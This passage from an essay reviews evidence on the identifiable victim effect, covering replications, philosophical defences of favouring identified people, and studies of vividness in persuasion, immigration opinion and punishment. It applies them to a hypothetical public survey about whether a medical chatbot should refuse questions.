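In the original experiment, the combination of one victim and identifying details accounted for about 6% of the variation in how much students offered, but in the replication it accounted for none. People offered about $3 regardless of how many children they read about, and giving names and faces to children of unstated nationality made no reliable difference. Reported distress and sympathy also did not differ in the way Kogut and Ritov had found.

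Majumder and colleagues consider several reasons why they might have missed a real effect. One is that their participants had to choose a whole number of dollars from zero to five, while Kogut and Ritov's students could name any amount. About 36% of those who read about an identified American child or group offered the full $5, and some of them might have offered more to a single child if they could have.

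People offered less to the Russian children than to the American children (d = 0.24) or to children with no identifying details (d = 0.19). The scale was therefore sensitive enough to pick up a fairly small difference in generosity, and participants were reading closely enough to notice the children's nationality. The scale would also have picked up an effect as large as the one in Kogut and Ritov's experiments. But each of the eight versions had only about 230 readers, so a comparison between any two of them is accurate to within about 0.18. The study could easily have missed a d of 0.10 for a single pictured child.

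The result for the Russian children also suggests that the content of a detail can matter more than its presence. A name and a nationality made these children more identifiable, and people offered them less. If a survey gave Daniel a foreign surname, respondents might be less concerned about him, and an average across many surveys with different names could then look like no effect.

Another possible reason is the photographs. Majumder and colleagues used Kogut and Ritov's own pictures, but distorted them slightly to make the children harder to recognise, and a distorted face may move people less. Nobody varied the distortion, so their data cannot test this. They reply that an effect that depends on one particular set of pictures would have little practical importance. That is a fair point about charities in general, but a company whose survey contains a very effective photograph would still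 have reason to worry about the effect.

They have a better answer to doubts about the sample. Earlier comparisons found that Mechanical Turk workers often give results similar to those of representative American samples. Ziano and Feldman, who worked on the replication, had also found consistent results between these workers and other groups, such as students. Israeli students in the early 2000s may still have responded differently from American adults in 2019. If so, the effect is not general, and a company could not assume that its own respondents have it.

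Feldman co-authored both replications, and both asked participants about hypothetical donations, so they are less independent than two studies by unconnected teams using different methods would be.

### Real money

The most common defence of the original findings is a reasonable one: people behave differently with imaginary money than with real money. *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, a 2026 paper on how charts affect donors, cites earlier research suggesting that real and hypothetical donations differ, and its experimenters therefore let participants donate part of their own payment. Lee and Feeley's figures weakly support this distinction. The average effect was r = 0.08 for money actually given, the only outcome for which the effect on its own differed significantly from zero. But the type of outcome did not significantly change the size of the effect.

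Lesner and Rasmussen's mailing and a second experiment with real money count against this defence. In *Victim's identification and social categorization*, Regasa, Galmarini and Porro (2024) asked 208 students at an Italian university to divide €10 between themselves and a charity that tutors adolescents with learning difficulties. The appeal described either an identified or an unidentified adolescent, from either an Italian or an immigrant family. Students gave more on average when the adolescent was unidentified, the opposite of what the researchers expected. When the adolescent was identified, students were more likely to give very small amounts and less likely to give the full €10.

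This is not strong evidence for a reversed effect. Regasa and colleagues acknowledge that their small sample gave the experiment little statistical power, and they did not preregister it. The students had already made two other decisions about donations, and they knew that only one in four choices would be carried out, so a euro given away cost them 25 cents on average. The result is mainly useful for showing how easily a study of this size can find an effect in either direction. Most of the early experiments were no larger, so a reader who dismisses this one for its small sample should be equally careful with them.

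In July 2026 Bekkers and colleagues released *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup*, a broader review of which findings about giving have held up when other researchers tested them again. According to Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, they report that the identifiable victim effect failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Some other findings held up, including that people give more when someone asks them directly, and about 60% of the replications they found agreed with the original study. The failure is therefore not just a sign that nothing about giving can be replicated.

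The review also gives a reason to expect that early results in this field are too large. Among papers whose statistics the team could check automatically, 13% contained an error that changed whether a result was significant, and 70% of those errors favoured the authors' hypothesis. These figures cover research on giving as a whole, so they do not show that any particular experiment on identified victims contains such an error. Some of the field experiments in the review may also be the same as those already described, so adding the two sets together could count them twice.

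Even if the effect required real money, that would not support the argument that vivid cases distort stated values, because someone who answers a question about Daniel pays nothing. Defenders who dismiss the replications because the money was hypothetical are also giving a reason why the original experiments are a poor guide to surveys.

### One child with a photograph

A more promising defence is that researchers have averaged over too many weak appeals, and that the effect is real for one child with a photograph and a moving story. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) tested this directly in several experiments, along with a different way of wording donation requests, and measured both what people felt and how much they said they would give.

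In the first experiment, some people saw a picture of a child and others saw none. The picture made no significant difference to how much they were willing to give. The researchers then strengthened the appeal by adding a verbal description of the child, and in a later experiment they also asked people to form a mental image. The more identifiable child aroused more emotion, but people were still no more willing to give.

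They next adapted material that had produced the effect in earlier research. Some people read about a hospital's work, and others read a personal letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer. Those who read the letter reported stronger emotions but were willing to give less. This may be because a gift could no longer help the child but could help the hospital's patients. If so, giving less was a sensible response to the information, not a failure of sympathy.

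These experiments are stronger evidence against the emotional explanation than a simple null result would be. Kogut and Ritov had found that a single child with a name and picture drew both more distress and larger offers, which suggested that the feeling led to the giving. In these experiments, the feelings differed, but the amounts either did not differ or differed in the opposite direction. A photograph of Daniel could therefore make respondents sadder without changing what they want the chatbot to do. But a survey that used people's worry about medical chatbots as a measure of their values would pick up the change in feeling.

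*The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many, and measured emotional responses, donations, volunteering and support for policies. It found no reliable difference in what people would do or support. This is one of the more relevant null results because policy support is much closer to a stated value than a donation is. Still, supporting a policy to help people is not the same as saying what rule a company should follow.

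Hart and colleagues suggest that conflicting results may come from differences between respondents. People who think less analytically may respond more to a single victim, while people who want their money to do as much good as possible may respond more to statistics. In a mixed group, these reactions could cancel out. Their experiments did not test this explanation, and researchers could easily invoke it after any null result. To make it credible, they would have to predict which people respond in which direction, and then confirm the prediction.

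People may weigh numbers badly even when a study finds no preference for one victim. Majumder and colleagues point out that eight dying children are a larger problem than one, yet people offered about the same for both. Those offers hardly reflect the size of the harm.

### When a small effect could change a decision

A d of 0.10 is too small to notice in any one person, and a laboratory experiment needs roughly 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. Whether it matters in a survey depends on how the survey uses cases and on how divided people are.

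Suppose a company asks 10,000 people whether its chatbot should refuse to answer questions about chest pain. All the figures in this example are invented. If the question mentions "a patient", 49.5% say yes. If it instead tells every respondent about a patient named Daniel and shows his photograph, their leanings shift towards refusal by d = 0.10. Assuming those leanings follow a bell curve, support rises to about 53.5%, which turns a narrow majority against refusing into a clear majority in favour.

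With 10,000 respondents, the usual margin of error is about one percentage point, so the company would have no reason to doubt the result. Asking a million people would reduce the margin of error but not the shift, because everyone would still read the same case. If some respondents had read about Daniel and others about the woman who stayed at home with a stroke after the chatbot refused to advise her, the two cases would at least have shifted answers in opposite directions.

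The same shift hardly matters when opinion is lopsided. If 80% already favoured refusing, Daniel's photograph would raise this to about 83%, and the company would make the same decision. The example also assumes that Lee and Feeley's average for gifts of money and time applies to opinions about a chatbot, which nobody has established. If the true effect is closer to the r of 0.002 that Maier and colleagues estimated, support for refusing in the evenly divided case would rise only from 49.5% to about 49.7%, and the majority would still oppose it.

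## The view that giving more to a known person can be right

Some philosophers think that a person who faces certain death has a stronger claim to help than a crowd who each face a slight risk, even if more than one of them will probably die. If these philosophers are right, someone who favours an identified victim may be expressing a value they would still hold after reflection. This defence doesn't depend on how strong the identifiable victim effect is, so the failed replications don't count against it.

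### The rule of rescue

In *Bentham in a box*, Jonsen (1986) gave the name *rule of rescue* to the feeling that we must save people who face imminent death. We throw ropes to the drowning and run into burning buildings, and he thought we bring the same attitude to artificial hearts and transplants. He recalled a group assessing whether a life-saving technology was worth its cost. The evidence suggested that it was not, but the group could not bring itself to draw that conclusion and decided in the technology's favour.

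Jonsen did not fully defend the rule. He thought the urge to rescue had great moral significance, but that it could also become a compulsion, "more instinctive than rational". He also noticed that the urge appears only when people openly judge a specific treatment, and that nobody objects when the same life-and-death choices are hidden in a general budget. This is close to the difference between asking people about a case and asking them for a rule.

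Oregon faced the problem when it tried to move public health money from transplants to services such as prenatal care for poor women. The state refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant for a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, and his death drew national attention. Newspapers could not write a similar story about the babies prenatal care would save, because nobody knew who they were.

McKie and Richardson (2003), in *The rule of rescue*, ask whether people follow the rule out of duty or sympathy. The answer matters for a survey because, on reflection, people may stand by a duty but disown a passing feeling. Anyone defending the rule therefore has to give a reason for it, and philosophers have looked for one in the size of the risk each person faces.

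### One person or 2,000

Suppose a health service can afford only one of two programmes. It can treat one patient who will otherwise certainly die, or it can remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death from each of 2,000 other people.

| | Treat one patient | Protect 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death without help | 1 | 0.001 |
| Expected deaths prevented | 1 | 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 |
| Strongest claim of any one person | Avoiding certain death | Avoiding a 1-in-1,000 risk |

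Protecting the 2,000 would prevent more expected deaths, but anyone who compares the claims of individuals will treat the patient, who has far more at stake than any of the others. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes this as a tension between two plausible principles, that we should save the greater number and that we should save those most at risk.

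The comparison of individual claims comes from contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an action is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists do not add up the claims of different people. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann, because no one with a headache has as strong a complaint as she does.

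They disagree about how to treat risk. Some compare the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. Anyone who has died by then has lost as much as the patient would have, so the larger number of deaths can determine which choice is right. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, instead compares people's claims before anyone knows the outcome, and discounts each possible harm by its improbability.

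His argument begins with a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Rüger illustrates the choice with values of 10 for full health, 8 for life with a paralysed leg and 0 for death. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to each child, and the second 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann would choose the second vaccine for her, and the same is true of every other child. About 1,000 children will die, but Frick thinks we can justify the choice to each of them, because it gave them better prospects when we made it.

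A third vaccine will cure 999,000 children but will certainly fail 1,000 whom doctors can already identify from their genes. With the second vaccine we know only that someone will die, but with the third "there is someone whom we know will die". Frick rejects the third vaccine, even though the expected number of deaths is the same, because we could not tell those 1,000 children that it was their best prospect.

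Frick then applies this reasoning to a miner named Jones, who will die unless his employer pays for an expensive rescue. The same money could instead fund safety improvements that cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future workers, preventing two expected deaths. If the choice were between saving Jones and reducing the risk for just one of those workers, we should clearly save Jones. None of the 100 has a stronger claim than that one worker, and contractualists do not add claims together, so we should still save Jones. By the same argument, the health service should treat its one patient.

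One problem with this view is that adding more people never changes its answer. If two million people each faced the 1-in-1,000 risk, treating the patient would lead to 2,000 expected deaths, but none of the two million would have a stronger claim than the patient. Frick concedes that his view "goes too far" when enough lives are at stake, and he would then also consider the total loss of life. Rüger replies that a theory is of little value if its supporters turn to other principles whenever they dislike its answer.

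### Somebody will die in either case

In a debate about spending on AIDS in Africa, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that prevention should come before treatment if it saves more lives, because "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, quotes them against Frick, who holds that people already ill have a special claim partly because we can identify them.

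In the health service's case, treating the patient would probably mean that some of the other 2,000 die. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least two of them die is 59%, that exactly one does is 27%, and that none do is 14%. Rüger makes a similar calculation for the miners, where the chance of at least two deaths is about 60%. He concludes that even people who compare complaints after the event need not abandon Jones, because they can take into account how likely two or more other deaths are.

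Rüger's main objection to Frick is that the answer changes with what we happen to know. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one weak and 25 strong. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, slightly but permanently disfiguring the people in them. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her life, since none of the other hostages would lose nearly as much.

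Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. Rüger values a disfigured life at 9.5 on the earlier scale. If the villain shoots at the weak box, each hostage has a 25/26 chance of full health, which is worth 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.52. Every hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the weak box, so Frick's view requires letting the person in it die. But Rüger cannot see how making the boxes opaque could make it acceptable to let one person die to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury.

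A defender can reply that every hostage would have agreed to the choice beforehand. That reply has some force, but it makes the right choice depend on how little everyone knows. Żuradzki makes the same point with vaccines. Frick thinks doctors should count children as identified if a simple, free test could show which of them a vaccine will fail, but not if the test would be extremely expensive. Making the test cheaper would then change what the doctors ought to do, although it would put no child in more danger.

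### Sharing chances fairly

In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Daniels (2012) requires very little for a victim to count as identified. Terry Q., lying injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner, is identified even to people who don't know Terry's name. The person who will have a similar crash tomorrow is a statistical victim. Daniels first thought this difference could not matter morally, but arguments on both sides convinced him that reasonable people can disagree about whether it does.

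One of his arguments for giving it some weight is that the concentration of risk matters. A person who will certainly die without help is worse off now than people who will probably be fine anyway, and it seems fair to help the worst off first. Stefánsson makes this idea more exact in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*. He argues that an increase in someone's chance of survival usually matters more, morally, when the chance is low, just as a first pair of shoes is worth more to someone than an eleventh.

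How much this favours the patient depends on how quickly the value of extra chances falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the moral value of a survival chance is its square root. Raising the patient's chance from 0 to 1 then adds 1. Raising one other person's chance from 0.999 to 1 adds about 0.0005, so doing this for 2,000 people also adds about 1, and the two programmes are almost equal. With a cube root, the 2,000 gains would add up to only about 0.67, so the patient's gain would be larger. In both versions, enough extra people would outweigh the patient, so Stefánsson avoids the result that is a problem for Frick. However, he allows that extra chances may become more valuable again when someone is very close to certain survival, as the 2,000 people are, so his argument may not apply to them.

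Caspar Hare objects to treating chances as goods at all, because people want to live, and someone who dies is hardly better off for having had a good chance of survival. Żuradzki adds a case in which sharing chances fairly counts against the identified person. Five men will die unless you act, and you can save either Anthony or one of the other four, without knowing in advance which of the four it will be. All five are in the same danger, but choosing Anthony gives him every chance, while the other option gives four men a 25% chance each. If chances are goods to distribute fairly, you should let Anthony die. Concern for people at concentrated risk therefore differs from concern for people we can identify.

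Hare's own defence, in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012), starts from the idea that when I do wrong, there is often a particular person I wrong. He asks whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves that no person is worse off as a result. Sometimes there may be no fact about whom their help would have saved. After a mass vaccination, for example, who would have died without it may depend on chance events that never took place. If so, the vaccination benefited everyone slightly, but we can't say of anyone that it saved their life.

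Hare proposes that, other things being equal, we should do something very good for one person before doing something fairly good for each of several, and that we should spread bad effects instead of concentrating them. This favours an identified person when one life is at stake on each side, but Hare adds that we have a stronger obligation to aid two "merely statistical" people than one identified person. So on his view the health service should protect the 2,000, while Frick's argument implies the opposite. Philosophers who think identification matters therefore disagree about whether it can outweigh one extra expected death.

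Żuradzki finds Hare's distinction precise but arbitrary. If a vaccine fails children at random, there may be no fact about whom a safer vaccine would have saved, but if it fails them because of a gene, there is such a fact, even when nobody can test for the gene. Parents would probably be surprised to learn that this difference affects what doctors owe their children. Żuradzki also knows of no experiment that has separated these two kinds of statistical victim, so the psychological evidence cannot show whether people care about the difference.

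### A name and a photograph

Frick, Daniels, Stefánsson and Hare give no weight to a name or a photograph in their arguments. If a survey shows a picture of only one of two patients who will certainly die without treatment, both still face the same risk and both are particular people. Żuradzki sees no reason to favour someone because a decision-maker knows their surname or identity number. Singer (2004) restates his claim that it makes no moral difference whether we help a neighbour's child or a distant stranger "whose name I shall never know".

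These arguments do little to justify the best-known experimental results. Small and colleagues' donors gave more when they were asked to help Rokia than when they were shown figures about millions of people. Those people were already short of food, so Rokia was not clearly in more danger than they were. Kogut and Ritov's students offered more to help one sick child than to help eight, although all the children were equally likely to die. A contractualist who lets numbers break ties would help the eight.

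The Habitat for Humanity appeal is a better candidate. A family the charity had already chosen stood to benefit from a donor's whole gift. Before the choice, each of the four families had perhaps a one-in-four chance of benefiting. Frick's way of comparing claims could justify giving somewhat more to the chosen family, although there is no evidence that donors reasoned this way.

Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in the essay collection *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, describe the preference as one for people "identified as those at high risk of great harm". Their description combines identification with high risk, the part philosophers find easiest to defend.

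A defence based on empathy could also justify the photograph's effect. The philosopher Michael Slote, for example, holds that our obligations reflect how a fully empathetic person would respond, and such a person responds more strongly to someone whose danger they can see, which a photograph makes easier. But people's empathy also depends on features that few would defend as reasons. Majumder and colleagues found that Americans offered less to sick children whom the appeal described as Russian. Slote could reply that a fully empathetic person would ignore nationality, but he would then have to explain why that person should not also ignore whether a charity had a picture.

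### What a vivid description can add

A separate defence of vividness does not depend on anyone needing rescue. A number can give the frequency of a harm but not a sense of what it is like to live with. To compare the vaccines, Rüger had to assume that life with a paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as life in full health. Most people answering a survey would also have to guess, and they might guess better after reading how someone with a paralysed leg works, climbs stairs and looks after children. If they then accepted a larger or smaller risk of death to avoid paralysis, the description would have helped them express their values.

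This defence covers only details about the harm, such as how an injury affects a person's day. It doesn't cover the colour of a girl's hair or the fact that she plays the trumpet. A picture of a wound might show how serious it is, but a picture of the person smiling before the accident shows almost nothing about the injury.

The defence also gives no reason to favour the person in the description. Someone who reads what paralysis did to one man learns roughly what it would do to a thousand other people, so they have reason to be more concerned about all of them. If their concern rises only for the man, what they learned about paralysis does not explain why.

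Critics can object that a vivid case usually describes the harm on only one side. In a survey that tells just Daniel's story, people who suffer because a chatbot refuses to answer remain part of a statistic. Even if the story is entirely accurate, respondents could compare the harms less well than if they had read no story.

Adding the story of the woman with the stroke would make the comparison fairer, but it would still leave out the many people who got a useful answer and were spared a little worry or an unnecessary trip to a clinic. Such small benefits are hard to make vivid, however many people receive them, so two equally moving stories can still give a lopsided picture of what a rule would do. The respondents would need to know how common each outcome is as well as what it is like.

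### When a gap between answers is a distortion

Respondents may answer differently about a single case than about a rate. Whether that difference is a distortion depends on what they would endorse on reflection. Philosophers cannot settle that for them, just as psychologists concede that there is no single correct amount to give. But the philosophical arguments help to show which causes of the difference people could sensibly endorse.

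The arguments about rescue give little support to a respondent who wants a stricter chatbot because of Daniel, since he is already dead and a new rule will affect only future users. His death may be good evidence about what the chatbot does wrong, but knowing his name and face doesn't help the respondent judge how often it happens.

Concentrated risk could still matter when people choose a rule. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to 1 in 1,000 people who ask about chest pain. At that same rate, the errors might fall on users at random or on everyone with one rare heart condition. On Frick's view, people who know they have the condition would have a far stronger claim against the chatbot than any user who faced a random 1-in-1,000 risk. A survey that gave only the rate would leave out this difference, which some respondents might count as a reason. Asking about one patient with the condition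 would reveal it, and a stricter answer need not be a distortion.

A respondent may also have a good reason for a choice but not choose because of it. Stefánsson accepts that people may often favour identified victims because they reason badly about statistics or care too much about the present. Someone might choose the one patient over the 2,000 because of a photograph, then sincerely explain that certain death is worse than a small risk. That is a respectable moral view, but the photograph still distorted the answer if the respondent would have chosen differently without it.

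Other respondents will reject the priority for concentrated risk altogether. Daniels asks how public policy should deal with this reasonable disagreement, and a company that consults the public faces the same question. If the company corrected every answer to match the expected number of deaths, it would be imposing one side's view on people who had considered the question and disagreed.

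## Whether vivid detail sways judgements of policy and blame

Most experiments on identified victims measured donations, but a company that asks the public about Daniel wants a judgement. Studies of how vivid descriptions affect people's attitudes to products, health advice, immigrants and wrongdoers are closer to value elicitation, although hardly any of them asked people to state a general rule.

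### Attracting attention and changing a judgement

The classic claim, made by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross in their 1980 book *Human Inference*, is that vivid information influences people more than dull information that is equally good or better as evidence. In one of their examples, a buyer chooses a Volvo because a magazine's survey of several hundred owners found it reliable. An acquaintance then describes a relative's Volvo that kept breaking down. The story adds one car to several hundred, but it may well put the buyer off. Nisbett and Ross thought vivid information has more influence because it attracts attention, prompts more thought and is easier to remember.

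The buyer wanted a reliable car all along, so his mistake is about the facts rather than his values. People who read about Daniel could make the same kind of mistake. If his death leads them to overestimate how often chatbots give dangerous advice, they will ask for a stricter chatbot even though they care no more about safety than before. Telling them the true rate may not correct the mistake for long. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023), in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, report that stories come to mind more easily than statistics. A panel that hears Daniel's story and an error rate at one meeting may therefore remember mainly the story at the next.

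In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the controlled experiments and found little support for Nisbett and Ross's claim. Concrete wording was usually no more persuasive than abstract wording, and pictures rarely helped. They called the effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola). Case histories often outweighed statistics, but Taylor and Thompson thought this might be because people make poor use of statistics, however vivid the case is.

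They also distinguished attracting attention from changing a judgement. A vivid story in a newspaper draws readers away from the duller stories around it, so it has more chance to influence them. In most experiments, people read a single message at the researcher's request, so vividness can't increase their attention much. If this is right, Daniel's story should have little extra influence in a survey with one short question, but more in a long briefing, where respondents might read about Daniel and skim the figures.

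People may also overestimate how persuasive vivid messages are. Blondé and Girandola describe two 1988 experiments by Taylor, Thompson and colleagues in which people who received a vivid message rated it as more persuasive but did not change their attitudes any more than people who received a plain one. A company therefore can't find out whether Daniel's story swayed its respondents by asking them how powerful it was.

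Blondé and Girandola's own average is more favourable to Nisbett and Ross. They pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vividness changed what people intended to do (d = 0.39) slightly more than it changed their attitudes (d = 0.31). Without a few extreme results, the averages fall to 0.22 for intentions and 0.17 for attitudes. The plot of effect size against precision was also lopsided in the way that publication bias would produce. A test of this pattern narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes), and Blondé and Girandola concluded that bias was unlikely, but with only 37 results on attitudes, a near miss is weak evidence against bias.

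Only three of those 37 results concerned anything other than health or a commercial product. One came from an experiment by Frey and Eagly that used a recorded editorial, perhaps the closest in the set to an argument about policy. The vivid version persuaded people less than the plain one (d = −0.46).

Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, argue that such reversals occur because the effect of vividness depends on whether the information people have in mind is favourable. Blondé and Girandola found some support for this, though from only six results. Vividness changed attitudes more in experiments where people had more positive thoughts about the message. If Daniel's story reminds respondents of nights when they couldn't reach a doctor themselves, more detail could make them want a chatbot that answers more questions.

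Vivid messages often contain extra information, so any effect may come from that information rather than the vividness. The "bone-crushing accidents" in Smith and Shaffer's warning are easier to picture than ordinary accidents, but they are also worse. Small and Loewenstein designed their donation experiments to avoid this problem with descriptions of victims.

### Anecdotes and statistics

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers on whether anecdotes or statistics are more persuasive. Anecdotes did better when the subject aroused strong emotions, for example because the threat was severe, concerned health or affected the reader personally. Statistics did better when the threat was mild, was unrelated to health or affected other people.

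Daniel's case involves a severe threat to health, which favours the anecdote, but many respondents will see it as somebody else's problem, which favours statistics. A question about a chatbot that quotes out-of-date train fares would favour statistics more clearly.

The effect of a story also depends on which outcome is measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, links statistics with changes in beliefs and attitudes, and stories with changes in intentions. The paper's explanation is that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, while intentions depend more on feeling. Surveys about values usually ask for attitudes, so this is mildly reassuring for a company worried that anecdotes will sway the answers.

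None of these comparisons isolates vividness, because anecdotes and statistics differ in several other ways. The messages were also meant to persuade, whereas a company that describes Daniel's death and asks what the chatbot should have done isn't openly arguing for an answer. Respondents may therefore be less influenced by the story, or less on their guard against it.

### Stories and the information in them

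Several meta-analyses have examined whether stories change minds. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found that people who received a story moved towards its point of view, with average effects of r = 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for both beliefs and intentions, and 0.23 for behaviour. These effects are fairly large for this field, but because the comparison was with control groups, some of the difference may come from facts in the story that a leaflet could have conveyed just as well.

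*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a much smaller average effect of r = 0.063. Stories had a significant effect on audio or video but not in print. This matters for surveys because most present cases in writing.

To find out whether the story itself matters, researchers have to compare it with a message that gives the same information in another form. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments on films, television and radio, with 24,380 participants, but only 14 of the experiments made this comparison. The table converts each correlation to d.

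| Comparison | Outcome | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid or plain message (Blondé and Girandola) | Attitudes | 0.31, or 0.17 without extreme results |
| Story or control (Braddock and Dillard) | Attitudes | 0.39 |
| Health stories (*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*) | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 0.13 |
| Broadcast or filmed story, or no relevant message (Rahmani and colleagues) | All outcomes | 0.24 |
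| Broadcast or filmed story, or the same information without a story (Rahmani and colleagues) | All outcomes | 0.23, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.60 |

The last two averages are almost equal, but they come from different experiments, and the interval around the second is so wide that the story could have made no difference or a large one. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that the whole effect came from the story rather than the information. For beliefs alone, the average advantage of a story over the equivalent message was 0.008. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that stories may be only slightly more persuasive than other messages, and that their main advantage may be that more people want to watch them. This is close to Taylor and Thompson's distinction, and it would give a story little advantage in a survey whose respondents have to read it anyway.

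Rahmani and colleagues also remark that stories rarely produce broad changes in people's values, and that attitudes usually change only on the issue in the story. Compared with hearing no relevant message, the average effect of stories on how important people thought an issue was was 0.16, but only four studies measured this and the interval included zero. A film about a medical error might therefore make viewers stricter about medical errors without changing how they weigh safety against access to advice.

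### A photograph and opinion on immigration

News reports often use one person's story to illustrate a social problem. Mara Ostfeld and Diana Mutz note that researchers have studied this practice under several names, including identifiable versus statistical victims. They suggest that the findings conflict partly because researchers have ignored how similar the victim is to the audience. Majumder and colleagues' result for Russian children fits this idea, although it concerned donations.

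Heizler and Israeli (2021), in *The identifiable victim effect and public opinion toward immigration*, tested the effect outside the laboratory by comparing survey answers before and after two events in 2015. In April, about 1,200 people drowned in the Mediterranean within a week. On 2 September, Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy, drowned when a small boat on its way from Turkey to Greece capsized, and newspapers around the world printed a photograph of his body on a beach. Interviewers for the European Social Survey were working in Portugal at both times. Opposition to immigration did not fall after the April drownings. It fell after Kurdi's death, then returned to its earlier level in a little over a month.

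A second paper by Heizler and Israeli, *Does a Tragic Event Affect Different Aspects of Attitudes toward Immigration?* (2024), looked more closely at which answers had changed. It compared 231 people who answered between 10 June and the end of August with 251 who answered between 3 September and 5 October. Opposition to admitting immigrants was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the later group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.43. The later group was also less reluctant to have an immigrant of another race as a boss or an in-law.

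Other answers did not change significantly. People were no less likely to think that immigrants took jobs or made crime worse, and they considered education and language skills about as important as before. Heizler and Israeli conclude that compassion changed the answers closest to helping, but not those that require more deliberate thought. The contrast with perceived threat is convincing, because perceived threat rose slightly while opposition fell. The contrast with skills is much weaker, because support for skill requirements fell by 0.09 standard deviations, and the gap between 0.09 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance.

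This is the best evidence so far that one case can change a general judgement. The survey asked whether Portugal should admit people from seven groups, including Muslims and people from poorer countries outside Europe, rather than what should have happened to Kurdi. An equally large shift in a survey about chatbots would turn a 50 to 50 split into about 59 to 41. But few survey cases will have as much impact as that photograph, which respondents had seen in the news for weeks.

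The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole change to Kurdi. Heizler and Israeli knew of no other relevant event in Europe during the period, but Germany began admitting refugees stranded in Hungary within three days of his death, and European governments voted later in September to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers. Only about 40 of the September interviews took place in the first half of the month, so most people in the second group had followed at least two weeks of news about refugees. Heizler and Israeli ran two useful checks: attitudes to gay people did not change after 2 September, and attitudes to immigration did not change around an arbitrary date in June. Neither check can separate the effect of the photograph from that of other news about refugees in September.

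The change may not have been a distortion, even if the photograph caused it. Some people might say on reflection that Kurdi's death made them take seriously a danger they had ignored. People's return to their earlier views a month later could mean that they reconsidered, or only that they forgot.

### Blame and punishment

Small and Loewenstein extended their work from victims to wrongdoers in 2005. Blanke and Twardawski describe the experiment in *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. Each player could keep their money or put it into a common pool that benefited everyone. Players who had contributed could then spend their own money to reduce the earnings of someone who hadn't. They punished more when that person was already identified, even though, as Small and Loewenstein stress, the identification conveyed nothing meaningful about them.

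People also reported more anger towards an identified wrongdoer, and this anger statistically accounted for the difference in punishment. Small and Loewenstein concluded that identification strengthens whatever emotion people already feel, whether sympathy or anger. The evidence for anger is better than the evidence for sympathy in their Habitat appeal, where reported feelings did not differ. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to feel angry, so some people may have reported more anger because they wanted to punish more.

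The players who punished had lost money because of the wrongdoer, but most survey respondents are bystanders, who seem to react differently. According to Blanke and Twardawski's review, Baron and Ritov expected people to punish identified offenders more harshly, but found that they wanted to punish them less. Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues found the same for minor offences such as littering. In a study of alleged sexual harassment by Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir, people thought better of an identified offender and were less willing to support disciplinary action or criminal charges. Conry-Murray (2024) notes in *Punishing Offenders* that people in that study judged identified victims more negatively, especially women.

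Blanke and Twardawski suggest that the punisher's role explains the conflict. In their account, a victim thinks mainly about the harm, so an identified offender gives their anger a target. A bystander thinks more about the offender's reasons, and a name or a picture makes it easier to see the offender's side. Two experiments by Kogut fit this account. People who imagined themselves as the victim wanted to punish an identified offender more, while people who took the offender's side, or no side in particular, wanted to punish him less. Blanke and Twardawski planned a direct test in which people read about a pickpocket either as the person he robbed or as an onlooker. Their explanation is plausible, but until someone compares the two roles directly, it rests on differences between studies that also used different offences.

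In a survey about blame, the description of the wrongdoer may therefore matter as much as the description of the victim. Respondents might blame a doctor with a name and a photograph less than "the hospital", even if the facts and the patient are the same.

### Identity, detail or added information

Identity alone can change how harshly people punish, at least when the people punishing are the ones who suffered. There is no comparable evidence for policy. The people who drowned in April 2015 were particular people whose fate was already settled, as Kurdi's was, yet opinion in Portugal did not change. Kurdi differed in being a single child with a name and a photograph, and he also received enormous publicity. It is impossible to tell from the study which of these mattered.

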